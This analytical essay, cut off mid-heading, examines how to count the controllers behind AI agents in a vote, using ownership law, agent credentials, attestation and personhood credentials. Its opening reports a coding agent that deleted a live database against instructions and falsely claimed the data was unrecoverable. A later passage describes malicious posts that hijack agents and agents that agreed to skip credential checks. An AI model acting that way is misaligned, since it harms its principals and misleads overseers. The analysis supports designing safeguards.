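Even a perfect record of principals would not make agents' behavior predictable. Arbel and colleagues ask readers to imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage, under a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart. The company should be liable if a manager ordered the killings or ignored obvious warnings, but usually it couldn't have known what the employee planned, and the employee could have prevented the killings by not committing them. They also cite a real case from 2025 in which a coding agent with a known principal deleted a company's live database during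 a freeze on changes, against an explicit instruction, and then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable.

Arbel and colleagues use this argument to support penalising agents as well as principals. It is stronger for liability than for voting, because an agent may take thousands of actions a day, and checking them all would cost more than the agent saves, but it casts only a few ballots. If A can read each ballot and correct it before the count, A still controls the agent even if it sometimes misunderstands A. If votes become final as soon as the agent casts them, A has less control than the register suggests.

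### How existing law counts parties by control

American law has dealt with similar problems for decades, because one person can easily create several companies or accounts. The closest match is the rule on large shareholders. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, anyone who gains beneficial ownership of more than 5% of certain classes of a company's shares must disclose it publicly, according to *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block.

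*Determination of beneficial owner*, a section of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a beneficial owner as anyone who "has or shares" the power to vote a share, direct its vote, or sell it. The power can be indirect, and it can come from a contract, a relationship or anything else. One share can therefore have two beneficial owners, each of whom adds it to their own total. Someone already counts as one if they can obtain the power within sixty days, for example by revoking a discretionary account. An ordinary lender that holds shares as security doesn't count until it has formally declared a default and decided to use the votes.

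Shareholders who act together count as one person and must add up their holdings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes a *group* as two or more persons who agree to act together to acquire, hold, vote or dispose of shares. How much agreement this takes is disputed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation wrote to the SEC that investors had understood the law to require a "meeting of the minds". In 2023 the SEC said the existence of a group doesn't depend solely on an express agreement, and that concerted action can be enough in some circumstances.

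Under this rule, anyone with power over two of the 24 agents would have to disclose it, since one vote is 4.2% of the total and two are 8.3%. A would have to disclose that it directs twenty. If B's and C's agents settled on a joint voting plan in a few seconds of messages, B and C would probably have to report as a group, even if no person at either company had signed anything. The SEC's broader reading suits agents better than looking for a meeting of minds. But the rule only requires disclosure, so A would still have its twenty votes.

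A second rule is meant to identify the people behind companies. The eCFR defines a company's beneficial owner as any individual who owns or controls at least 25% of it or exercises "substantial control" over it. Substantial control has no percentage threshold, and it includes being a senior officer, being able to appoint or remove one, and having substantial influence over important decisions, such as major spending or the choice of business lines. The definition excludes creditors, people who act only as nominees for someone else, and ordinary employees whose influence comes from their job.

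A register of agents following this pattern would name every person with at least a quarter share in an agent and everyone with substantial influence over how it votes. At A, it would name the people who can tell the engineer what instructions to type in, but not the engineer. It might well name D's consultant, even though D can reject the consultant's drafts. The register would give the companies people to question, often several for one agent, but they would still have to decide how many votes to allow.

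Far fewer companies now have to report their beneficial owners. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), a final rule of August 2026 exempts US companies and US persons, and the department will delete what they had already reported. Foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report their foreign owners. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to overturn the change, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. A separate rule in the eCFR, for customers of financial institutions, covers each 25% owner and one individual with significant responsibility for running the company. Including that individual is useful for agents, because there is always a name to record even if no one owns 25%.

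The third rule limits power directly by capping the positions that one trader may hold in some futures contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which sets the caps, adds together accounts under common control so that nobody can avoid a cap by opening more of them. Under the version adopted in 2016, traders generally had to include every account whose trading they controlled or in which they held a stake of 10% or more. It exempted companies that traded independently of their owner, with separate systems and no knowledge of each other's decisions.

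If the cluster capped each controller's votes in the same way, A could not exceed the cap by starting more agents. But the exemption would let A claim twenty separate caps if its twenty departments had each built their own agent and kept their votes secret from one another. That would be reasonable if head office had really given up the right to tell the departments how to vote. If it could take that right back before an important ballot, all twenty agents should count as A's.

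American sanctions law goes further and adds up the stakes of different people. The eCFR's *Entities owned by one or more persons* extends sanctions on certain people to any entity in which they own 50% or more, individually or together. Two such people with 25% each are enough, even if neither controls the entity. A cluster that had banned two companies for cheating could use the same test to stop them from returning through a jointly owned agent.

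### Control links among the five companies

Suppose the cluster now has nine voting agents and votes on ten kinds of question. A fully controls agents 1, 2 and 3. A and B own agent 4 equally, and each has half the say in how it votes. C owns agent 5, but under C's contract with A, A's instructions settle the agent's vote on six kinds of question and C decides the other four. B, C, D and E also have one agent each that nobody else can direct.

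```
A --100%-- agents 1, 2, 3
A --50%--- agent 4 --50%-- B --100%-- agent 6
A --60%--- agent 5 --40%-- C --100%-- agent 7
D --100%-- agent 8
E --100%-- agent 9
```

The companies decide that agents with a common controller should count as one party, and that an agent with no controller should count as a separate party. They then have to choose how much influence over an agent makes someone its controller.

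| Say needed to be a controller | Agents that count together | Number of parties |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 1, 2 and 3 | 7 |
| More than 50% | 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 6 |
| At least 50% | 1 to 6 | 4 |
| At least 25% | 1 to 7 | 3 |

None of these thresholds gives the obvious answer of five. High thresholds turn shared agents into extra parties. If a controller needs more than half the say, nobody controls agent 4, so it counts as a sixth party. A and B could add a hundred more parties by starting a hundred more agents on the same equal terms. Low thresholds merge separate companies into one party. At 50%, B is counted together with A because they share one agent. At 25%, B and C are in the same party, although they share no agent and may never have been in contact.

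B and C are joined because the companies treated common control as *transitive*, meaning that if one agent is under common control with a second, and the second with a third, then the first is also under common control with the third. Common control need not work this way. Agents 6 and 4 are under common control because B has a half share in one and all of the other, and agents 4 and 1 are under common control because of A, but no company has any say over both agent 6 and agent 1.

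The relation is transitive whenever each agent has exactly one controller, because the agents then fall into separate groups. If a controller needs a share of at least t, an agent can have up to 1/t controllers (rounded down). A 25% threshold therefore allows four controllers, and any threshold above 50% allows at most one.

The shareholder rule avoids this problem because it assigns each vote to everyone who shares power over it, and doesn't merge shareholders merely because they have power over the same share. A then has a say in five of the nine votes, B and C in two each, and D and E in one each. These add up to eleven because agents 4 and 5 each count twice. The double counting does no harm if the aim is to limit power, since it helps to know that A has a say in a majority of the votes even though it has sole control of only three. But the companies can't allocate votes this way, because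 they would hand out eleven votes for nine agents.

They would do better to give each company one vote and shared agents none. C would then vote through agent 7. If agent 5 were C's only agent, A would cast C's vote on six of the ten kinds of question, and on those only four controllers would cast the five companies' votes.

Control of a real agent would be harder to express in percentages. The votes attached to shares can be counted, but instructions have no natural unit, and the four kinds of question that C kept might matter more than A's six. The contract's exit terms could matter even more. If C can dismiss A at a month's notice, C would already have the power over all ten under the sixty-day test.

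### When control is taken, abandoned or unused

An outsider can take over an agent without its owner noticing. 10a Labs examined 228,684 Moltbook posts and classified 3,378 as explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to make agents run commands on their owners' computers. Some of the software behind these agents can read local files and install new skills, so an agent that obeyed such a post could do serious damage. 10a Labs warns that a few people could steer large numbers of agents this way, but its count of posts doesn't show how many agents obeyed them.

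If an intruder rewrites the instructions of the agents owned by B, C and D, the register will still list three controllers, even though the intruder controls all three votes. The companies should cancel those votes and let the owners vote again. They also need to distinguish a takeover from persuasion. If another agent's argument convinces B's agent to switch sides, B can still tell it to switch back, so B remains in control. After a takeover, B's instructions no longer work, or B doesn't know that it needs to give any.

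An agent that pays for its own computing from what it earns is so far mostly a topic of discussion. In 10a Labs' sample of 4,943 popular posts, 83 were about agents' economic value, including the idea that they could support themselves. Such an agent would have no funder, but funding does not make someone a controller. A person who can still change the agent's instructions controls it.

A difficult case is an agent whose maker has deliberately discarded the keys so that nobody can direct it. Under the shareholder rule, a person who uses a trust or another device to shed beneficial ownership, as part of a plan to evade the reporting rules, still counts as the owner. The cluster could likewise treat an agent's maker as its controller if the maker gave it fixed instructions and then gave up its own access. If there was no such plan and nobody controls the agent, a count of controllers gives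 no reason to grant it a vote. Whether it could deserve one for other reasons, perhaps inside a company of its own, is a separate question.

The most common case is probably an owner who stops paying attention. Suppose E set up its agent a year ago and nobody has looked at it since. E is still the controller, because it could still change the agent's vote. If E has closed down, or the only employee with the password has left, E may have lost that power, and the hosting firm may be the only party able to change anything. Whoever runs the register should ask each controller to confirm its entry from time to time, and suspend the agent's vote if nobody answers.

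Under some exchange rules, a broker that holds shares for a client may vote them on routine matters when the client hasn't given instructions, and doing so doesn't make the broker the shares' beneficial owner. The broker needs instructions to vote on contested matters or on those that could substantially affect shareholders' rights. The companies could similarly let unsupervised agents vote on maintenance windows, but require a new instruction from the controller before a vote on whose jobs run first.

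## What an agent's certificate can prove

The cluster's register lists a controller for each agent, but nothing yet stops company A from entering twenty false names. The companies could ask for certificates. A *certificate*, or *credential*, is a statement about an agent that an issuer signs with a private key. Anyone who has the issuer's public key can check that the issuer made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The statement may still be false, because issuers can lie or make mistakes.

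When A's agent presents a certificate and asks for a ballot, the companies might want to establish four different claims:

- *Continuity*: this is the same agent that registered last month.
- *Configuration*: it runs a particular model with particular instructions and tools.
- *Authorisation*: a particular person allowed it to vote.
- *Uniqueness*: no other registered agent has the same controller.

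Keys give good evidence of continuity, and signed permissions give good evidence of authorisation. Configuration is harder to show and requires special hardware or a lot of computation. None of these techniques establishes uniqueness, which a rule of one vote per controller depends on.

### Identifiers and continuity

Chan and colleagues propose IDs for AI systems that would work like aircraft tail numbers. A tail number identifies one Boeing 747 and links to its maintenance history and to facts about all 747s. An AI system's ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, and the attributes are any information attached to it. For a basic version, they suggest as attributes a document describing the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of the instance that started this one and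 any instances it has started. A saved conversation would keep its ID when the user reloads it, but a model would get a new system code after further training.

An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge a new one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, and digital signatures prevent forgery. To catch a genuine ID on the wrong agent, the cluster can ask the agent to sign a random number that the cluster has never used before. A correct signature shows that whoever answered has the private key now.

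This is good evidence that the same key is in use, but A could give the key to a different agent, with a new model and new instructions, and the signatures would look the same. Chan and colleagues also point out that people could lend their IDs or use them to get something for someone else, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. B's registered agent could cast one ballot on A's instructions, and its signature would still be valid.

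Even a genuine ID can contain false information. Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. Anyone who followed a link to that document would have read an authentic description of an older version.

The links between parent and child instances would help with counting. In one hypothetical case, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts sub-agents with several AI providers to make the calls. The phone company has recorded each sub-agent's ID, so the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But the user could avoid a link by copying the conversation into a new instance by hand. To detect that, the provider would have to search users' inputs for similarities. Chan and colleagues think such searches may be appropriate only where the stakes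 are high.

### Permission for an agent and its sub-agent

Many websites handle permissions with OAuth 2.0, the system behind the screens where a user allows a calendar app to read an airline booking. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of identity standards for agents, argues that agents break two of OAuth's assumptions: that a person is present to give consent, and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. An agent may act long after its user has logged off, and may call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged have to either let the agent impersonate the user by reusing the user's token, or give it a permanent key with broad powers.

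*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tokens instead. A *token* is a small piece of data that a program presents to a service to show who it is or what it may do. Suppose A's operations manager wants an agent to vote on the cluster's rules. She logs in to an *OpenID provider*, a service that confirms people's identities, such as Google or A's own staff login, and receives a *user ID token*. She then registers the agent with the provider to create an *agent ID token*, which contains the agent's identifier and can also describe its abilities and limitations. Finally, she signs a *delegation token* that permits the agent to vote for A.

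The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If someone tries to use the manager's permission with a different agent, the hashes won't match. The token should also include an expiry date or an address where the cluster can check whether the manager has withdrawn her permission. She can limit what the agent may do. South and colleagues want those limits to rest on fixed rules that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of files the agent may read, because a language model could misread an instruction in plain English, or an attacker could trick it. The model may turn the manager's instructions into rules, but she has to approve them.

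*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) gives a sample token for an agent that manages email. Its instance number supports a claim of continuity. Its model field, "gpt-4", is a claim about configuration, and the token can include hardware evidence to support it. Its delegator field, "user_456", supports a claim of authorisation. The token allows the agent to read email, draft replies and view a calendar, and it expires after 24 hours. It describes only one agent and one account, so it doesn't show whether user 456 has other agents or whether the person behind the account has other accounts.

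Suppose A's agent starts a sub-agent to read last month's job logs. The sub-agent needs permission to read the logs but not to vote. South and colleagues describe a similar case in which a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of the permission, "read-only access" to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. If A's two agents do the same, the records form a *delegation chain* from the manager to the agent to the sub-agent. The cluster can then reject any ballot the sub-agent tries to cast.

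Services can't yet rely on such chains. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that includes a delegation chain others can verify cryptographically. Software errors can also remove the limits that a chain is meant to pass on. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents and blockchains interact, describes an audit of a type of blockchain account whose owner can issue temporary keys with separate permissions. Because of a programming error, all the keys shared the same permissions. The survey also cites an experiment in which AI agents had to check each other's credentials and occasionally agreed to skip the check. The cluster should therefore leave credential checks to ordinary software.

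### Checking which model an agent runs

A's agent ID token may name a model, but the provider may only be repeating what the manager typed in. *Hardware attestation* uses evidence from a chip instead. Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what runs there. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of what it has loaded. It then signs both the hash and a fresh random number from the cluster, using a key that depends on the manufacturer. The cluster checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects for the approved model and instructions. The random number stops A from reusing an old report.

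This works only if the manufacturer is honest and the chip is secure. Researchers have broken the protection of Intel's SGX, one of the best-known systems. SGX also has only about 90 megabytes of fast protected memory, far less than a large language model needs, though newer Nvidia chips can protect AI calculations too. If A rents its model, the chips belong to the developer or a cloud company, so A needs their cooperation to produce a report. The hash covers only what the machine loaded at the start, so messages that arrive during the debate may change how the agent votes without changing the hash.

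A *zero-knowledge proof* can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model's weights or requiring trust in a manufacturer. But generating the proof is slow. Xia and colleagues report that the first system to do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, took up to 15 minutes for one full pass. Another system takes 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. It could prove a one-word vote in a few minutes, but if the agent reasoned for 1,000 tokens first, the proof would take almost 42 hours.

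*Optimistic verification* takes less computation. Everyone accepts the agent's output unless someone challenges it within a set period and shows that it is wrong. This needs at least one honest challenger who can repeat the calculation. It could suit the cluster, since a company that loses a vote has a reason to check A's work. But A would have to reveal its agent's instructions to its rivals, and the result wouldn't be final until the period ended.

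Xia and colleagues conclude that no current method gives strong enough guarantees for large language models in high-stakes uses. Trusted hardware is the most widely used in industry, but it provides the weakest evidence of the three methods. It would probably be enough for most votes on a computing cluster.

### The registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the blockchain system in which researchers found many suspicious ratings, tries to work without a central registrar. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025 as a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs, and it was still a draft in April 2026. It has three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

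According to Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, the identity registry gives each new agent the next number in a sequence. That number, the blockchain and the registry's address together identify the agent worldwide. The entry is a digital token that links to a file with the agent's name, description and contact points. Anyone can register an agent by calling a function, and can call it again to register another.

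The owner of an entry can also change the file or transfer the agent to someone else. If B sells its agent to A, the agent keeps its number and its ratings. The number therefore shows that the registry entry is the same, but the agent's owner, instructions and model may have changed. In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, an AI developer objected that the agent's signature doesn't include the language model, even though changing the model can greatly change how the agent behaves.

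The reputation registry stores scores from 0 to 100. When an agent accepts a task, it signs a permission for the client to rate it. This prevents strangers from rating the agent, but A can have nineteen of its agents hire the twentieth. If B, C, D and E each give the twentieth agent 40 and A's other agents each give it 100, its average is about 90. Ethereum's text acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and warns against relying on averages that include every client. Users are expected to decide which raters to trust, but they can't do this well unless they know who controls the raters.

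The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner or operator submits the work and chooses a validator, which might repeat the calculation, verify a zero-knowledge proof or examine a report from trusted hardware. The validator then posts a score from 0 to 100. The score can support a claim about configuration if the validator is reliable, but A could choose a validator it runs itself. The proposal leaves any penalties for dishonest validators to other systems.

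### Casting the ballot

Suppose the companies use all of these checks except the blockchain registries. A's agent has discussed the proposal, and its sub-agent has read the logs. A's agent now submits a signed "yes". The cluster's software makes the following checks before it counts the vote.

| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs a fresh random number | Whoever answered has the registered key | A has put a different agent behind the key |
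| The chip's report matches the approved hash | The machine loaded the approved model and instructions | Messages during the debate have changed how the agent votes |
| The manager's signature is valid and both hashes match | She gave permission to this agent | Someone above her decides how it votes |
| The permission is current and includes voting | She hasn't withdrawn it, and the voter isn't the log-reading sub-agent | A thief has the key and nobody has noticed |
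| No other agent in the register has her as delegator | She has registered only one agent under this account | Nineteen colleagues have registered one each |

A's agent passes every check. The next day, nineteen of A's other employees log in with their own accounts, register an agent each and sign their own delegation tokens. Their agents also pass, and none of the employees has lied, since each did authorise an agent. But head office tells all twenty how to vote.

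### Why uniqueness doesn't follow

Continuity, configuration and authorisation are facts about one agent, but uniqueness also depends on every other agent in the register. On Monday, when A had one agent, its certificates were valid and the uniqueness claim was true. On Tuesday A registered the other nineteen, which made the claim false but didn't change the original agent's certificates. Those certificates therefore can't prove that the agent is unique.

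Let c(i) be the controller of agent i. Agent i is unique if c(j) ≠ c(i) for every other registered agent j. Certificates about agent i could at best establish c(i), so the companies would also need to know who controls every other agent. Delegation tokens don't provide this even when every agent has one, because they identify whoever signed the permission. The controller may be someone else, such as the signer's employer or a rival that has secretly bought the signer's cooperation.

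Xia and colleagues define identity uniqueness more narrowly. Their formula is

a_i ≠ a_j ⟹ id_i ≠ id_j,

which means that two different agents never have the same identifier. A's twenty agents satisfy it if each has its own number. A fair count of controllers would need a different condition, id_i ≠ id_j ⟹ c(i) ≠ c(j), which A's agents clearly violate.

Xia and colleagues say that a reliable way to register agents is "only half" of what is needed, and that the harder half is to stop one operator from creating many agents that appear independent. This is the ninth of their open problems. They add that limits on AI systems' voting power and legal accountability for those systems both assume that AI voters "can be counted as distinct entities", which no current standard guarantees.

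They suggest three possible foundations for a solution: fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from operators, and deposits that an agent's owner could lose. Model fingerprints would bring back the problems of counting agents by their weights, and A can easily rent two models. Operators' statements would help if false ones carried a serious penalty, but someone would still have to detect them. Deposits make extra agents more expensive but don't show who controls them.

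### Standards and government plans in 2026

The standards for identifying agents are mostly unfinished. Xia and colleagues examined 70 Ethereum proposals and found 13 aimed directly at AI or agents, of which only two were final. They describe one of the other eleven as under formal review in their text, but their chart shows all eleven as drafts. None of the proposals on delegation and permissions was final. A final proposal has a stable text but may have few users, and some drafts are already in use. The count covers only Ethereum, so it doesn't measure progress on OAuth or other internet standards.

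Those are largely the responsibility of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In April 2026, *AI Identity* described an IETF draft on delegation chains as still at an early stage. Flanagan attended the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, where agent identity came up repeatedly. The OAuth working group and another on identifying running software held a joint session. One of its subjects was the difference between a program's identity and that of one running instance of it, a distinction existing standards haven't always made. A separate exploratory session dealt with tracing what agents do with the authority they receive.

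Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that contacts it. She argues that not all of these questions are about identity, and that knowing which software sent a request does little to help the service decide whether to allow it. Her account suggests that in November the participants were still deciding what information agents should provide, and to whom. The discussions she describes concern software, authority, traceability and privacy. Counting the controllers behind a group of agents would be a separate task.

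Estonia wants to be the first country to create official identities for AI agents. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a proposal from his AI advisory board on 17 June to develop "AI ID codes". A person or company could give an agent limited powers, for example to view data, prepare a document, or make a payment below a certain amount. Others could check whom the agent acts for and what it may do. bne IntelliNews' *Estonia plans world's first digital identities for AI agents* (2026) also describes the scheme as a plan, and the government's announcement gives no date for the first codes.

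The Estonian proposal is mainly about authorisation, and would help greatly with that, because a government that already issues digital identities to its people is well placed to confirm who authorised an agent. But the announcement mentions no limit on how many agents one person or company may have, and a limit would make little sense for most of the uses it describes. A company may want one agent to prepare its tax declaration and another to pay its suppliers. Using the codes for voting would require adding a rule about how many votes each person or company gets.

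### Objections to certificates

Certificates can add to the privacy risk Flanagan describes, in which services combine what each has learned about a person. South and colleagues acknowledge that an OpenID provider could track a person's agents across all the services they use.

One remedy is for the provider to give each service a different pseudonym for the same person. A hotel and the cluster could not then match their records by pseudonym, but the cluster could still detect a person who registered twice with the same account. Another is the *verifiable credential*, a signed statement that an agent can present without going through a central provider each time. Its holder can reveal only some of the facts in it, such as that an employee of A authorised the agent. This is better for privacy but can make counting impossible. The cluster can give A one vote if the credentials show only that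 an employee of A authorised each agent, but if they show only that "an eligible person" did, it can't determine whether one person or twenty authorised twenty agents. Personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person with only one such credential from an issuer, are an attempt to solve this.

A central registrar could exclude a company it disliked, invent voters, or lose everyone's records at once. Several independent issuers would reduce these dangers, but A could then register one agent with each of them, and the cluster would receive twenty valid certificates from twenty issuers. To prevent this, the issuers would have to compare their records, which would recreate much of the central register. Given Douceur's result, an open network probably can't do without some authority of this kind. The five companies could run the register jointly, publish every addition and removal,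 and let a company appeal if the others exclude it.

Keys can also be stolen. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns of this and of weaknesses in the authorities that issue certificates. It adds that IDs could help attackers single out particular agents and their users. A thief who has copied the key of B's agent can vote as B without registering anything, and other companies may blame B for what the thief does. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Short expiry dates limit the damage. A token like the one for the email agent is useless after a day, although a thief who also has the manager's key can sign a new one. *AI Identity* describes keeping the real credentials in a secure vault and giving the agent only a reference to them, so that an attacker who tricks the agent into revealing what it knows doesn't get the credentials.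 The cluster could also send B a receipt for every ballot and allow a day for corrections before it announces the result.

The people most likely to misuse agents are the least likely to register them. Chan and colleagues accept that IDs can't prevent all misuse, and they don't want services to shut out every agent without one. They suggest requiring IDs mainly where an agent can do real damage, such as when it moves large sums of money or contacts people. Elsewhere, a service could limit how many requests an unidentified agent may make. People who run agents on their own machines would need an easy way to get an ID, and Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of security certificates to websites.

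The reply is simpler for a vote, because the cluster can refuse a ballot to any agent that hasn't registered. But it can't stop unregistered agents from influencing the result. A could register one agent, accept one vote, and have nineteen others write its arguments or contact the agents of B, C, D and E under invented names. Certificates wouldn't show who controls the nineteen, so the companies would have to look for signs of common control in what the agents write and do.

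## Limiting agents by person or by cost

Certificates can't show that A's agent is unique, because A can always start another one beside it. *AI Identity* points out that human login checks ultimately rest on one body, which lasts from one session to the next and is hard to clone. But an agent's weights, instructions, memory and key are all data, so anyone with access to them can make a second agent that passes every test the first one passes.

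Because each person has only one body, people can be given the kind of test that Douceur asked for, one that nobody can pass twice at once. At a *pseudonym party*, everyone who wants a credential collects it in person at a meeting. All the meetings take place at the same hour, so someone who attends in Leeds can't also attend in York. Methods that give each human being one credential or one vote are called *proof of personhood*. Pseudonym parties wouldn't work for agents, because A would send twenty if the cluster invited them to gather online at the same hour.

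The companies can still limit what anyone gains from extra agents. They can allow each verified person a fixed number of agents, or they can charge for every agent.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing who. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and it must be impossible to trace what the person does with it from one service to another, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Adler and colleagues think AI systems can't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography, and their proposal relies on both limits.

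To find out whether an applicant already has a credential, an issuer can check an identity document, compare a fingerprint or iris scan with earlier ones, or ask existing members to vouch for the applicant. Vouching is good evidence that an applicant exists but poor evidence that they have no credential yet, since a person with two separate circles of friends could get one through each. People also lose credentials, sell them and have them stolen, so issuers have to make credentials expire or periodically recheck their holders.

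Suppose the cluster opens to the public, and a researcher named Maria wants her agents to use it. When she enrols with an issuer, her phone creates a secret s and a matching public key, and the issuer lets her add that one key to a list of valid keys. The issuer can record that Maria's passport number has been used without recording which key is hers. When she registers an agent, her phone sends the cluster a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the secret for some key on the list. It also sends a *nullifier*, a number computed from her secret and the name of the service:

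N = H(s, cluster).

H is a hash, so the cluster can't compute s from N. Maria's agents all produce the same N at the cluster, and a different number everywhere else that can't be matched to N. To enforce "at most k agents per person", the cluster counts how often each N appears and refuses any agent after the kth. This reveals which agents belong to the same person, but not that person's name.

A service that doesn't need to know which agents belong to the same person can let her add a slot number j between 1 and k, so that N = H(s, cluster, j). Her agents then appear unrelated, and an agent over the limit still fails because it has to reuse a slot. Adler and colleagues mention a limit of three accounts that a website couldn't link to one another. For collective decisions, the linked version is usually better. Adler and colleagues give the example of a buyer at an online auction who uses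 several personas to submit low bids and convince the seller that an item is worth little. The seller would need to know that the bids share a source, but not who it is.

### Systems that tie agents to people

The best-known attempt to do this for agents is AgentKit, which Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, released as a beta in March 2026. It extends World ID, the credential of the company's World project. The highest tier of World ID verification requires an iris scan by a device called the Orb, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. A person can delegate their World ID to several agents. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains that websites can tell that those agents belong to one person and can set limits per person instead of per bot. In an announcement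 quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, World called uniqueness "the missing piece" and pointed to Moltbook, where a few individuals had used large numbers of agents to promote particular crypto tokens.

World later tested the system by offering 500 hats, limited to one per verified human. Agents found the online shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, people in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500, and nobody got an extra hat by using more agents. The trial shows that the software can apply a quota per person, but it provides little evidence about cheating, because hardly anyone would rent a stranger's credential to get a second hat. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reported that by October World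 was offering banks a set of tools that included agent verification.

Outsiders have been cautious about World. Biometric Update's reporter asked whether anyone knew what its phrase "programmable proof of unique human" meant. The Paypers considered adoption uncertain, depending partly on how the industry weighs biometric checks against privacy. Adler and colleagues note that several governments investigated or restricted the project's collection of biometric data, though some later lifted their bans. They also note that outsiders can hardly verify that a proprietary scanner has no back door, and that linking a credential to a cryptocurrency, as World does, complicates the issuer's relationship with its users. Two of the paper's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper thanks a Tools for Humanity employee for his help, but it states that it endorses no particular system.

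*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a different arrangement for China that divides the information between two bodies. The Ministry of Public Security verifies each person once and knows the name behind a reference number. A second body, SIC, knows which agents belong to that number but not whose number it is, so it can count a person's agents without knowing the person's name. SIC can also build up a profile under that number, and the two bodies together could put a name to the profile. Adler and colleagues want to make that impossible. Owners register each new agent's key with SIC themselves. Registration is voluntary under present law, so the count includes only the agents that people choose to register.

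### Renting a credential

A quota limits the number of agents per credential, but people can pass their credentials to others. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify themselves and then hand the account to an AI system. Similarly, bots can already get past the puzzles that websites use to block them by forwarding each puzzle to a human solver for a fraction of a cent.

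If a buyer has a budget B, each credential rents for p, and the quota is k votes per person, the buyer gains

k × ⌊B/p⌋ votes,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The running cost of the agents is small enough to ignore. With $10,000 to spend and some assumed prices, the result is:

| Rent per credential | Credentials | Votes if k = 1 | Votes if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
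| $20 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| $100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Suppose 1,000 researchers register at the public cluster with one agent each, and all of them oppose a rule that A wants. At $20 per credential and one vote per person, A can outvote them by renting 1,001 credentials from outsiders for $20,020. If A rents from the researchers themselves, it needs only 501, for $10,020, because each rental also removes an opposing vote. A higher quota makes outvoting them cheaper unless everyone uses it. If k is 3 and the researchers still run one agent each, A needs only 334 outside credentials, for $6,680. The cluster can keep outsiders out by closing registration before anyone proposes the rule, but that doesn't stop A from paying people who are already registered.

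Selling a vote is also easier when an agent casts it. In a polling booth, someone who has taken a bribe can still vote as they like without the buyer knowing, but a buyer who runs the agent can watch it vote. A seller could take the money and then cancel the credential, and Adler and colleagues point out that easy cancellation makes credentials less attractive to steal. But if cancelled credentials are too easy to replace, some people will end up with two that work.

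Even so, the quota makes cheating far more expensive. Without it, A would need only 1,001 new agents, which cost almost nothing. Adler and colleagues expect a limit of one credential per person to also raise the rental price, because the supply is limited and anyone who rents out their only credential has to do without it.

### Other ways a quota per person fails

If each of m issuers allows a person k agents, one person can have mk agents. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer could shut a person out of every service at once, and they consider three accounts per person a much smaller problem than a hundred. Allowing three accounts is reasonable for a discussion forum, but in a close vote it triples the weight of anyone who enrols three times. It also weakens their argument about rental prices, since a person with three credentials can rent out two and keep one. Issuers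 that all rely on the same state identity card could check with one another whether someone has already used it. A service could also accept only issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

Some people can't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, and they expect refugees to have particular trouble. Credentials could rely on fingerprints or irises, which nearly everyone has, but the scanners may be less accurate for some groups, and a hostile government could deny its critics access to them. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials will exclude fewer people if services require them only for additional features. This helps little with a ballot, because a person without a credential couldn't vote.

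Companies are not people in the sense Adler and colleagues use, so none of the five companies could hold a credential. They could let their employees register instead. But if Company A has 2,000 employees and Company E has 12, a quota of one agent per person would give A about 167 times as many votes as E, although the two may have an equal stake in the decision.

A credential also doesn't show who decides how an agent votes. If A's head office directs the agents of twenty employees, the credentials correctly show twenty different people. No one at A has bought, stolen or forged a credential, so stricter checks at enrolment wouldn't help.

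### A price for each agent

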